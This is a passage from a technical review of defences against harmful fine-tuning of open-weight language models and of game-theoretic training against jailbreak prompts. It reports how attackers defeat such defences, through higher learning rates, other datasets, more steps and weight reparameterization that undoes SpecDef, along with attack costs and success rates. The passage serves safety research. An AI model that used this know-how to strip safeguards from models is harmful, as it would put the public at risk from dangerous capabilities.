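plus terms of order ε², where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two gradients and *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how fast the curvature of each loss changes. A smaller ε tightens the bound until rounding errors take over. The bound is loose when a gradient is short, as the harmless one often is in a well-trained model.

Unlike the customer of a fine-tuning service, Wang and colleagues' attacker holds the weights and can choose the learning rate and optimizer. They report that SEAM kept harmfulness very low under weak attacks, while strong attacks with high learning rates and plenty of harmful data destroyed the model's general abilities. The guarantee on ε covers only how accurately the developer computes the cosine, not how long the gradients stay opposed once an attacker starts to change the weights.

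### PATCHER: long attacks that the developer reuses

Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune for far longer than one step, or even 64. A longer simulation would be more realistic, but repeating it for every update would take a lot of compute. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which avoids this by using each simulated attack many times.

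The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data for 300 steps, changing all of its weights. The difference between the attacked weights and the original ones is the attack vector δ. The developer then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse harmful requests both with and without this vector, minimizing:

½*s*(*x* + δ) + ½*s*(*x*)

Here *s* is the prediction loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. The developer then runs a new attack on the improved model and repeats the cycle, for 15 cycles in total. This takes 4,500 attack steps, whereas a fresh attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training. A version that runs attack and defence in parallel took 1.55 times as long but needed about 91 gigabytes of memory instead of 35.

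Keeping δ fixed for 1,000 steps while the model changes takes the first-order shortcut at its word.

### What the error bound says about long attacks

The case for PATCHER rests partly on a bound for the relative gradient error, which is the distance between the gradient that the developer uses and the true hypergradient, divided by the length of the latter. As long as this error is below 1, a small enough step along the estimate improves the model's safety after the attack. Let *k* be the number of steps in the real attack and *j* the number in the simulated one, with *j* no greater than *k*. Both use the same data and learning rate η. The relative error is then at most:

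1/[(1 − η*M*)ᵏ(1 − η*N*)ᵏ⁻ʲ] − 1

*M* is an upper bound on the curvature of the attacker's loss. *N* combines the curvature of the developer's loss with the size of the attacker's gradients relative to the developer's. A longer simulation brings *j* closer to *k* and removes the factor with *N*. The factor with *M* remains because it comes from the product of matrices that the shortcut omits. This factor grows with the length of the real attack.

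The bound can therefore become useless quickly, even when the simulation is the right length. If η*M* is 0.1, as in the steep direction of the earlier example, the bound passes 1 after seven steps and reaches about 850 after 64. The simplified form in the paper's main text, which keeps only the terms proportional to η, gives 6.4 for 64 steps. For an attack of 2,000 steps, the exact bound stays below 1 only if η*M* is less than about 0.00035, which means a curvature below about 35 at the experiments' learning rate of 0.00001. These figures are only a rough guide, because the proof assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments use AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately.

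When the bound exceeds 1, the theorem no longer guarantees that the gradient is good, though it may be. Even when the bound is informative, it explains little of PATCHER's success. For a real attack of 2,000 steps, with η*M* and η*N* both set to 0.0001, extending the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps lowers the bound only from 0.48 to 0.45. In the experiments, the same extension turned a weak defence into a strong one. Perhaps the longer attack moves the weights far enough that the developer trains the defence on a model resembling the one a real attacker would produce.

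A second theorem covers reuse of the vector and assumes that the simulated attack is as long as the real one. In its simplified form, the extra error from reuse is proportional to η², but it also grows with the number of attack steps times the number of reuses, so a small η doesn't guarantee a small error. If the learning rate times each curvature is 0.001, then with 300 attack steps and 1,000 reuses the simplified bound is 0.65 and the exact one is 2.39.

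In the measurements, the defence weakened as the developer reused each vector more. When the developer used each vector 200 times, the attack succeeded on 8.8% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The success rate rose to 11.0% with 500 uses and 18.2% with 1,000, the setting for the main results.

### PATCHER's results depend on the attacker's data

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The attacker trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table compares ordinary refusal training with PATCHER on three sets of harmful requests, after attacks that used harmful examples from three sources. Each cell gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, first with ordinary training and then with PATCHER.

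| Source of the attacker's data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% → 18.2% | 38.8% → 18.1% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% → 37.1% | 29.8% → 18.8% | 66.6% → 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% → 71.4% | 25.2% → 15.7% | 71.1% → 57.3% |

The paper's headline reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% are relative. In percentage points, they are 37.8, 20.7 and 32.1. These figures are for the first row, where the attacker's examples come from BeaverTails, the dataset the developer also used for the simulated attacks, though the individual examples differ.

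The protection is weaker when the attacker uses another dataset. After fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO, the attacked model complied with 71.4% of AdvBench requests, less than five points below the figure for ordinary refusal training. An attacker who wants compliance with such requests would choose Toxic-DPO, which is free to download. For AdvBench, the attack success rate relevant to a safety claim is therefore at least 71.4%, not 18.2%.

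## What happens when the real attacker differs from the simulated one

PATCHER lost most of its effect on AdvBench when the attacker switched to a different dataset. An attacker can also train longer, use a higher learning rate or alter the weights before training. Such choices test two of the five premises. The response-set premise is that the attacker's options are the ones the developer modelled, and the best-response premise is that the attack the developer tried is close to the attacker's best one.

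The first defences for large language models depended on details of the tests. *A Few Steps Further* recounts that when Qi and colleagues repeated the evaluations of RepNoise and TAR in 2024, a new random seed, a different implementation of the training code or another prompt template could overturn the original conclusions. A random seed only sets details such as the order of the examples, and an attacker can easily change it.

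### Training for longer

The simplest thing an attacker can do is retrain the model for more steps. *A Few Steps Further* tested six defences this way on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The defences were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, an unlearning method that prepares a model for small changes to its weights, and SDD. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with irrelevant text, in the hope that retraining it will damage its other abilities.

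The attacker trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. Every attack ran at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. The researchers measured harm and capability at 21 points in each run. A judge model scored harm from 0 to 1 by rating how useful the answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts would be to the person asking. The capability test was 600 multiple-choice questions, which the attacked model answered.

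All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their harm scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs the score rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to the final score, which was between 0.515 and 0.527 for the six defended models and 0.528 for the undefended one.

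The attack did not always make the model less capable. On Llama 2 at the highest rate, the harm score under Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while capability improved from 45.1% to 53.7%. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under harmful training, but on Zephyr its harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception. Its harm score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA also lowered capability to 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. After the attack at the highest learning rate, capability was 37.8%. VAA was less effective on Qwen3, where harm peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly chance level. An attacker can keep a copy of the model from the peak, so the final score understates the harm, although capability was already falling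 as harm rose.

Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between the defences mean little. Chance could explain the smallest increase, but not an increase in all 72 runs. The study used one dataset and one training objective, and an attacker who can vary both would do at least as well. It left out nine of the fifteen defences it surveyed, including every method that removes harmful information, and it did not test PATCHER. The researchers also had to adapt the unlearning method from another task, which may have weakened it. The attack made only three passes through the data, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail under a longer one.

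### Training at a higher learning rate

An attacker who stays within the expected number of steps can still choose better settings. The two earlier results for TAR, at a low learning rate and at one ten times higher, came from a larger comparison in which Rosati and colleagues retrained models with ten existing defences on part of a set of hazardous biology questions and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average number of steps some of these models needed to pass 60% at four learning rates.

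| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the highest rate, all ten defended models passed 60%, and the slowest took 126 steps on average. Compared with the undefended model at the same rate, TAR multiplies the attacker's work by between three and seven at the three higher rates. A developer who tested TAR only at the lowest rate, and compared it with the undefended model at the highest, would conclude that the factor is more than 50. Even the smaller factor may overstate TAR's effect, because the TAR model started further from 60%, at 29% compared with 48% for the undefended one.

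TAR did even less for refusals, as its own evaluation had suggested. At the higher rates, more than 60% of the TAR model's answers became harmful after 46 to 103 steps of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 40 to 96 steps for an undefended Llama model. RepNoise roughly doubled the number of steps. At the lowest rate, only 10% of the RepNoise model's answers were harmful after 2,597 steps.

Rosati and colleagues looked for the reason in the weights. The defended models' weights had almost the same overall properties as an undefended model's, so the defences had not made training unstable. Instead, the loss on harmful data seemed to be unusually flat around the released weights, which stops an attacker who takes small steps but not one who takes larger ones. To test this, they altered the weights to increase the curvature of the loss without changing the models' answers. RMU and RepNoise models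 that had resisted 510 steps of training now passed 60% accuracy after 23 and 26 steps. TAR was somewhat more resistant, averaging 51% accuracy, though the model broke down in at least one run.

### Searching for the best attack

A developer who wants to know the attacker's best response has to search for it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated this search and ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which were published versions of Llama 3 with a built-in defence. It tested nine kinds of attack on each model, including fine-tuning on harmless data, several forms of harmful fine-tuning, and manipulation of the model's internal activations. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that caused the most harm without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth.

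This is close to the capability-constrained attack success that Muhamed and colleagues defined, except that 40 trials give only a lower bound on the true maximum. Without the limit on lost capability, the most harmful setting for one Qwen3 model reduced its score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%, and such a model would be little help with anything difficult.

At least one attack raised the harm score of each of the 21 models above 0.74, on the same kind of scale from 0 to 1. A form of fine-tuning that borrows from jailbreaks was the most effective attack on 14 of them, with an average score of 0.84. But ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an attacker who knows only that method does almost as well.

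TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of that drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. They applied seven defences themselves to three base models. Four of the seven, including Booster, changed the average harm after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models.

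Their last experiment tests whether the defences fail because they are badly tuned or because they model the attacker badly. They weakened the fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples in the data, and searched for its most damaging settings. They then tuned Booster and a version of TAR against this attack. Tuning reduced the harm score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama 3. After full-strength fine-tuning, every tuned model had a harm score of at least 0.82.

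A developer who knew only the first result could report that they had found a strong attack within the limits they set and had nearly eliminated the harm. That report would be correct for an attacker with 64 steps and very little harmful data. Solving the game better would not have revealed the problem, because the error is in the response set, meaning the attacks that the game allows.

The study covers only refusals, and most of its models are small. In preliminary tests, Llama 3 reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 with 8 billion, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model.

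### SpecDef: slowing training at every learning rate

If existing defences fail because the attacker can take larger steps, a developer might try to make larger steps impossible. In the toy example with the loss (*w* − 3)², a learning rate of 1.1 moved the weight farther from the minimum at each step. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss with curvature *c* diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2/*c*. The curvature in the example is 2, so the limit is 1. If the curvature were 10,000 times higher, the limit would be 0.0001. In a model with many weights, steps that small make almost no progress in directions with ordinary curvature.

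Rosati and colleagues call their method for doing this SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. They prove that the curvature of the loss has a lower bound that grows with this value. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a chosen number and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The published model's scores on standard tests changed by no more than one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

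With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain a Llama model on hazardous biology failed at all five learning rates. Within 13 steps on average, the model became so much worse at predicting ordinary text that the researchers counted it as collapsed. Causing the same collapse in every attack on the model's refusals took a multiplier of a million. A small multiplier can help an attack succeed sooner, because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable. The method also prevents legitimate customers from fine-tuning the model, since it slows training on any data.

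The same paper proves that this protection is limited. The theorem covers networks made of weight matrices with fixed activation functions between them, and assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives do not amplify changes much. Under these conditions, changing the weight matrices is the only way a developer can raise the curvature without limit while keeping the model's output the same. Rosati and colleagues extend this result to common architectures, such as those of language models, under further technical conditions.

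An attacker who understands the method can then reverse it by adding layers to the model. If *M* is the largest singular value in any layer, a network with *k* times as many layers can compute the same function with no singular value above *M* to the power 1/*k*. If *M* is a million, the attacker can reduce it to 1,000 with twice as many layers, to 100 with three times as many, and to 10 with six times as many. If the developer squares *M*, the attacker has to double the number of layers to get back to 10. The developer can therefore force the attacker to add more layers, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of *M*.

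In practice, the number of weights needed to undo SpecDef grew somewhat faster. For a model with 360 million weights, it was about 4 times the protected model's own count when the multiplier was 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. The theorem limits each layer's singular value but not the product of these values, and Rosati and colleagues note that moderate values in many layers compound. Even in the most demanding case, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning had removed this model's refusals within 10 steps.

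The theorem applies to methods that protect a model by raising the curvature, which TAR, RMU and RepNoise do not do. It is a reason to expect little from future curvature-raising defences against a skilled attacker. The evidence on existing defences is experimental.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pre-training

All the defences so far start from a model that has already learned the harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the material from the pre-training data. This method has no simulated attacker, so the developer cannot model one wrongly. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two of about 6,000 terms related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents. Filtering did not noticeably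 reduce the models' other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers related to biological threats, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered model. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps, less than a tenth as many. However, filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with a passage that contained the answer, every defence they tried failed. They also doubt that filtering works against general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can learn without precise knowledge.

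In their February re-test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the most strongly filtered model on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark itself, rather than on papers, and tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 48% after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it passed 60% after 126 steps, or about 750 questions. Larger batches also overcame its resistance at the lower rate, in around 200 steps.

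The unfiltered model scored only 53% on this benchmark before any fine-tuning, so the attacked model did better than a model trained on all the documents the filter removed. It probably learned something about how to answer the questions as well as the biology behind them, so its score doesn't show that 126 steps restored everything the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on this benchmark, and for their own tests they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Shortcuts specific to this benchmark could explain more of the attacked model's score than practice with the multiple-choice format, since training on general multiple-choice questions raised scores by only about two points.

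A fairer comparison would run the same attack on the filtered and unfiltered models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues did this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), using three random seeds and 293 training steps. They also ran the attack after changing the weights in a way that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same.

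| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, weights changed first | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, weights changed to slow training | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change eliminated the filter's advantage on the questions used for training. A change in the opposite direction made the unfiltered model, which had read every document, as slow to learn as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance of its own. The results on new questions support a weaker conclusion, because the filter's advantage there only shrank, from about 15 points to 6. With three seeds, it is hard to know whether the remaining 6 points are real. The table also does not show how fast the unfiltered model would learn after a change designed to speed it up, which is needed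 to compare best responses.

They also give a mathematical argument that does not depend on these runs. A model with no information about the harmful examples may still learn them very quickly, because what it learned from harmless data can bring it close to the harmful task. They construct a simple case in which a model with no information about the correct answers learns them in a single step. Proof that a developer removed all the harmful data therefore does not establish how long an attacker needs.

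A developer can also go beyond filtering by training the model to predict dangerous text poorly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker, using the fastest learning rate, needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For models with a billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens if the model was only filtered and 2.09 million if it also had the extra steps, about 20 times as many. The factor was only 3 for models with 113 million weights, so the method may work better on larger models.

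Two million tokens are still about a hundredth of a percent of the model's pre-training data. That is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions.

### What a delay is worth

Commitment held in all these experiments, since the developer's weights stayed as they were at release. The premises about the response set and the best response failed, often by enough to turn a reassuring result into an alarming one:

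| Defence | Premise that failed | Harm under the attack the developer planned for | Harm under another attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, tuned on Qwen3 | Response set: more steps and more harmful data | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| PATCHER, on AdvBench | Response set: another source of data | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| TAR, on hazardous biology | Best response: a higher learning rate | 31% | 64% |

For TAR, which premise fails depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims resistance at all learning rates, the premise about the attacker's best response fails, but if the developer claims resistance only at the lowest learning rate, the premise about the attacker's response set fails.

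A defence that delays harmful fine-tuning without preventing it limits harm only from attackers who stop early, so its value depends on what the additional steps cost. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A defence that multiplied the number of steps by seven would raise the cost to about $700. One attacker can pay this and upload the altered model, so if 1,000 people want it, the extra $600 comes to 60 cents per person.

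A delay is more useful against people who are not trying to break the defence. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful. A customer who does this has no reason to raise the learning rate or continue until the refusals disappear, so a few hundred steps of resistance may be enough. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did not regain hazardous knowledge when trained on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas a defence added after pre-training quickly stopped working. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues recommend delay-based methods against accidents but not against determined attackers.

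A defence gains more against a determined attacker by requiring more data than by requiring more fine-tuning steps. The attacker can train on the same examples repeatedly, but somebody has to find or write new ones. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands, and they place more hope in the cost of data. They took their attack data from biological, chemical and cybersecurity datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. They do not know how much of this material an attacker would need. The February re-test used only about 750 questions, but it did not show how much usable knowledge the model gained from them.

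## Prompt attacks: who moves first, and what an equilibrium would guarantee

A model receives an attacker's prompt before it responds, an advantage it lacks against fine-tuning. Researchers who treat prompt attacks as a game therefore disagree about who leads. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) makes the defender the leader. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose a prompt first and the defender respond.

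### First with the weights, last in the conversation

The developer fixes the weights before users write their prompts. In a game over weights, the developer leads, and the user follows by searching for a prompt that the finished model handles badly. In a game over a single exchange, the user leads with a prompt and the model follows with its response.

Both descriptions are correct because the weights amount to a rule that assigns answers to prompts. The developer commits to the whole rule before the first prompt arrives, and the model then applies it without a new decision by the developer. Answering last helps the developer only if training has produced a good answer to that prompt.

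A longer conversation alternates between prompts and answers, so a modeller can start a round with either. Han and Zhu start with the model's answer, which the attacker sees before writing the next prompt. With this order, the defender has to consider how each answer could affect later prompts, because an answer that is harmless in itself may still help the attacker write a follow-up that succeeds. This problem doesn't appear in a single exchange.

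Nobody can search every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu's defence explores some of them and blocks prompts that closely resemble ones that worked in reality or in simulation. They call the result a local equilibrium if the average success rate of prompts near the current one is low. But an attacker needs only one success. If one of 100 nearby prompts works, the average is 0.01, yet someone who tries all 100 will get the answer. In tests on DeepSeek-V3 with a limit of 200 rounds, the stronger of two search methods succeeded 79 times without the defence and 39 times with it.

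### When the best answer does not depend on the attacker

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender together in a game called AdvGame. The attacker is a language model that receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing what is requested. The defender, a separate language model, sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A third model judges the results. A KL penalty with strength β discourages both players from moving away from their reference models.

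Let *y* be the attacker's prompt, *z* an answer and *R*(*y*, *z*) the defender's reward. Suppose that the defender were a huge table with a separate row of answer probabilities for every prompt. The best row for prompt *y* would then be:

π\*(*z* | *y*) = π_ref(*z* | *y*) e^(*R*(*y*, *z*)/β) / *Z*(*y*)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and *Z*(*y*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula does not contain the probability that the attacker sends *y*. A change in the attacker's tactics affects how often the defender uses each row, but not the best content of that row. Knowing the attacker's strategy would therefore not change how a developer fills in the table.

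In a zero-sum game, the order of moves would then make no difference. In a general-sum game, a developer who commits first may still gain by deliberately giving a worse answer, just as committing to the hardened model helped in the release game. A provider might refuse a whole subject because the refusals send attackers elsewhere, even though answering would be better if each case were judged on its own.

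### Shared weights and hidden intent

A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts, so a change that improves one answer also alters others. If *g*(*x*, *y*) is the defender's average payoff when a model with weights *x* answers prompt *y*, and ρ(*y*) is the probability of that prompt, the developer maximizes the sum of ρ(*y*)*g*(*x*, *y*) over all prompts. A table with a separate entry for each prompt could maximize every term at once, but when prompts share weights, raising one term can lower another. The attacker's choice of ρ then determines which terms matter most.

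Suppose a very limited model gives every prompt a danger score and refuses those above a single threshold. One harmful prompt scores 0.9, a harmless one 0.6 and a second harmful one 0.5. If the attacker uses only the first harmful prompt, a threshold of 0.7 is ideal because the model refuses that prompt and answers the harmless one. If the attacker switches to the second, the developer must either let it through or lower the threshold below 0.5 and refuse the harmless prompt too. A lookup table with a separate decision for each prompt could refuse both harmful prompts and answer the harmless one.

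More weights would reduce this conflict, but the defender still would not know why someone is asking. In AdvGame, the best answer depends on whether the original request was harmful. The judge knows this, but the defender has to infer it from the prompt. When people with different purposes send the same prompt, even a table with a row for every prompt has to treat them all the same way, and the best entry for that row depends on how many of them are attackers.

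The order of moves then matters again, as an example with invented numbers shows. Every day, 80 ordinary users send an ambiguous prompt, and an attacker can send the same prompt up to 40 times. The provider gains 1 from answering an ordinary user and loses 4 from answering the attacker, who gains 1 per answer. A refusal is worth 0 to everyone.

A provider that must commit to its model first will refuse the prompt, because if the model answered, the attacker would send all 40 requests and the provider would get 80 − 160 = −80. But if the provider adjusts its model faster than the attacker changes tactics, the attacker does best to send only 19 requests. The provider then answers everyone, because doing so yields 80 − 76 = 4. Both sides prefer this outcome to a blanket refusal, although it produces 19 harmful answers a day instead of none.

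### Three equilibrium results

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and a refusal always earns 0. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every prompt safely.

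To prove this, suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be at most −1. But the defender would get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium.

This argument also covers prompts that the attacker does not send in equilibrium, because the attacker could switch to any that would draw an unsafe answer. It depends on the attacker wanting whatever is worst for the defender. An attacker with another goal might have no reason to switch, so the defender could still answer some of those prompts unsafely.

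Wen and colleagues point out a second limitation. If the defender chooses its answers at random, the theorem bounds only the average reward for each prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, and the best response to the first is a refusal, worth 0. The defender answers the second with a helpful response worth 1 with probability 0.6 and an unsafe response worth −1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.2. The attacker always sends the first prompt because its average reward is lower, so the defender loses nothing by handling the second one badly. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a user who sends the second prompt gets an unsafe answer 40% of the time.

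Wen and colleagues rule this out by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has a refusal or another fallback answer with a reward of at least 0, and define an answer as unsafe if its reward is negative. An optimal defender gives only answers with the highest available reward. Because of the fallback, that reward is at least 0, so every answer the defender might give is safe. In the example, the defender would always give the helpful answer to the second prompt.

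The proof does not use the attacker's payoff. The theorem is about a defender that gives the highest-scoring answer to every conceivable prompt. Such a defender would be safe against any attacker, but training one is hard.

Paulus and colleagues find that the KL penalties in AdvGame leave exactly one best table for the defender and one for the attacker, so the game has a single Nash equilibrium. This result does not guarantee safety, because the same penalties keep some harmful answers possible. The formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the reference model could give that answer.

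How much harm remains depends on the judge. AdvGame assumes that the odds of the judge preferring one answer to another are e raised to the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the odds of the model giving one answer rather than the other at equilibrium are the reference model's odds times the tenth power of the judge's odds.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a safe or a harmful answer to a prompt. If the judge prefers the safe answer 60% of the time, the odds in its favor are 1.5 to 1. The formula raises these odds to the tenth power, which makes the safe answer about 58 times as likely as the harmful one and leaves the harmful answer with a probability of about 1.7%. If a disguised request misleads the judge into preferring the harmful answer 60% of the time, the same formula gives that answer a probability of about 98.3%.

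### How far the trained models are from these equilibria

None of the three results guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say this about their own theorem. Wen and colleagues call an exact solution intractable for large models and approximate it by alternately training the attacker and defender. AdvGame's uniqueness result applies to the tabular setting, but its algorithm trains neural networks.

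*MAGIC* provides a direct test of whether training reached the equilibrium, because Wen and colleagues used the same judge, Qwen3Guard, to reward the defender and to evaluate it. In their equilibrium, the defender would never answer a harmful request in a way that Qwen3Guard classifies as harmful. The trained Qwen2.5-7B model still did so for 19.8% of the attack prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, down from 70.1% before training. Since the theorem covers all prompts, the training cannot have reached the equilibrium.

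Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, also adds reward terms that are not in their theorem, for following a format and for preserving the meaning of the original request. They interpret these terms as constraints on the players, including a constraint that the defender not refuse harmless requests, and argue that the theorem still applies unchanged. But its proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraint on refusals forbids. The proof would need a permitted defender that answers every harmless request and handles every harmful one safely, which may be impossible when intent is hidden.

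The theorems also allow the attacker to send any prompt, but the attackers used in training are small language models that rewrite requests from a fixed dataset, mostly in a single message. Wen and colleagues tested their defended 7-billion-weight model with conversations of several turns and counted a request as a success if any of ten strategies worked. The defense lowered the success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%. In Liu and colleagues' own test with long conversations, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate from 88% to 80% for a model of the same size and from 76% to 66% for one with 14 billion weights.

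In these theorems, "safe" means whatever the judge rewards. Both methods sum two rewards, one for harmlessness and one for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If each reward is either +1 or −1, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as an unnecessary refusal, so it meets the theorems' condition for a safe answer. To avoid this, harmlessness must count for more than the second reward.

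Judges can also disagree about whether a defence works at all. Three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B with and without Self-RedTeam on the same two collections of attack prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Evaluation by | DAN, original model | DAN, Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak, original model | WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 39.0 | 22.2 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
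| Wen and colleagues | 32.7 | 32.3 | 70.1 | 44.2 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 36.3 | 36.3 | 69.6 | 41.1 |

All three groups found a large improvement on WildJailbreak. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, only Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, found one. The groups used different judges, but that may not fully explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues report an average over three training runs, while the other groups tested the published model, possibly with different settings.

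### Why the attacker's reward should not simply be the opposite

The zero-sum form is convenient for proofs but can make a poor training objective. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, showed this for image classifiers. As in Gao and colleagues' game, the attacker alters each image slightly to cause errors. Because an error either occurs or does not, the number of errors provides no useful gradient. Developers therefore replace it with a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy (here, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class).

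This replacement works for the defender because the smooth loss is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it also limits the error. An attacker who raises the bound may achieve nothing, because the error can stay at zero.

Suppose an image classifier chooses among ten classes, and the first is correct for a given image. Alteration A makes the classifier give the first class a probability of 0.11, the second 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. Alteration B makes it give the first class 0.49, the second 0.51 and the others zero. Only B causes an error, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks A. A defender who trains against this attacker trains on the wrong images and gets no guarantee of robustness.

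Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the margin by which the classifier's highest score for a wrong class exceeds its score for the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes an error. In the example, using the probabilities as scores, the margin is −0.01 for the first alteration and 0.02 for the second, so the attacker now chooses the second, which causes an error. The defender still minimizes the cross-entropy, so the problem is bilevel with two different objectives, although the players' real interests remain opposed. An attack based on the margin matched AutoAttack, a much more complex standard method, at finding errors in leading robust classifiers.

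Paulus and colleagues raise a different objection, to making the attacker's reward the defender's with the sign reversed. Their defender should respond to a harmful request with a deflection, a readable answer that offers safe information on a related subject. On the judge's 10-point scale, an excellent deflection scores 8 to 10, while direct answers and unreadable text both score 0 to 2. With opposite rewards, the attacker would therefore be rewarded as much for making the defender write gibberish as for obtaining dangerous instructions. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender badly prepared for real attacks.

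AdvGame therefore swaps the reward criteria instead of reversing the sign of the defender's reward. The attacker earns its reward if the defender complies when the original request is harmful, or deflects when it is harmless. The attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, so producing gibberish does not help.

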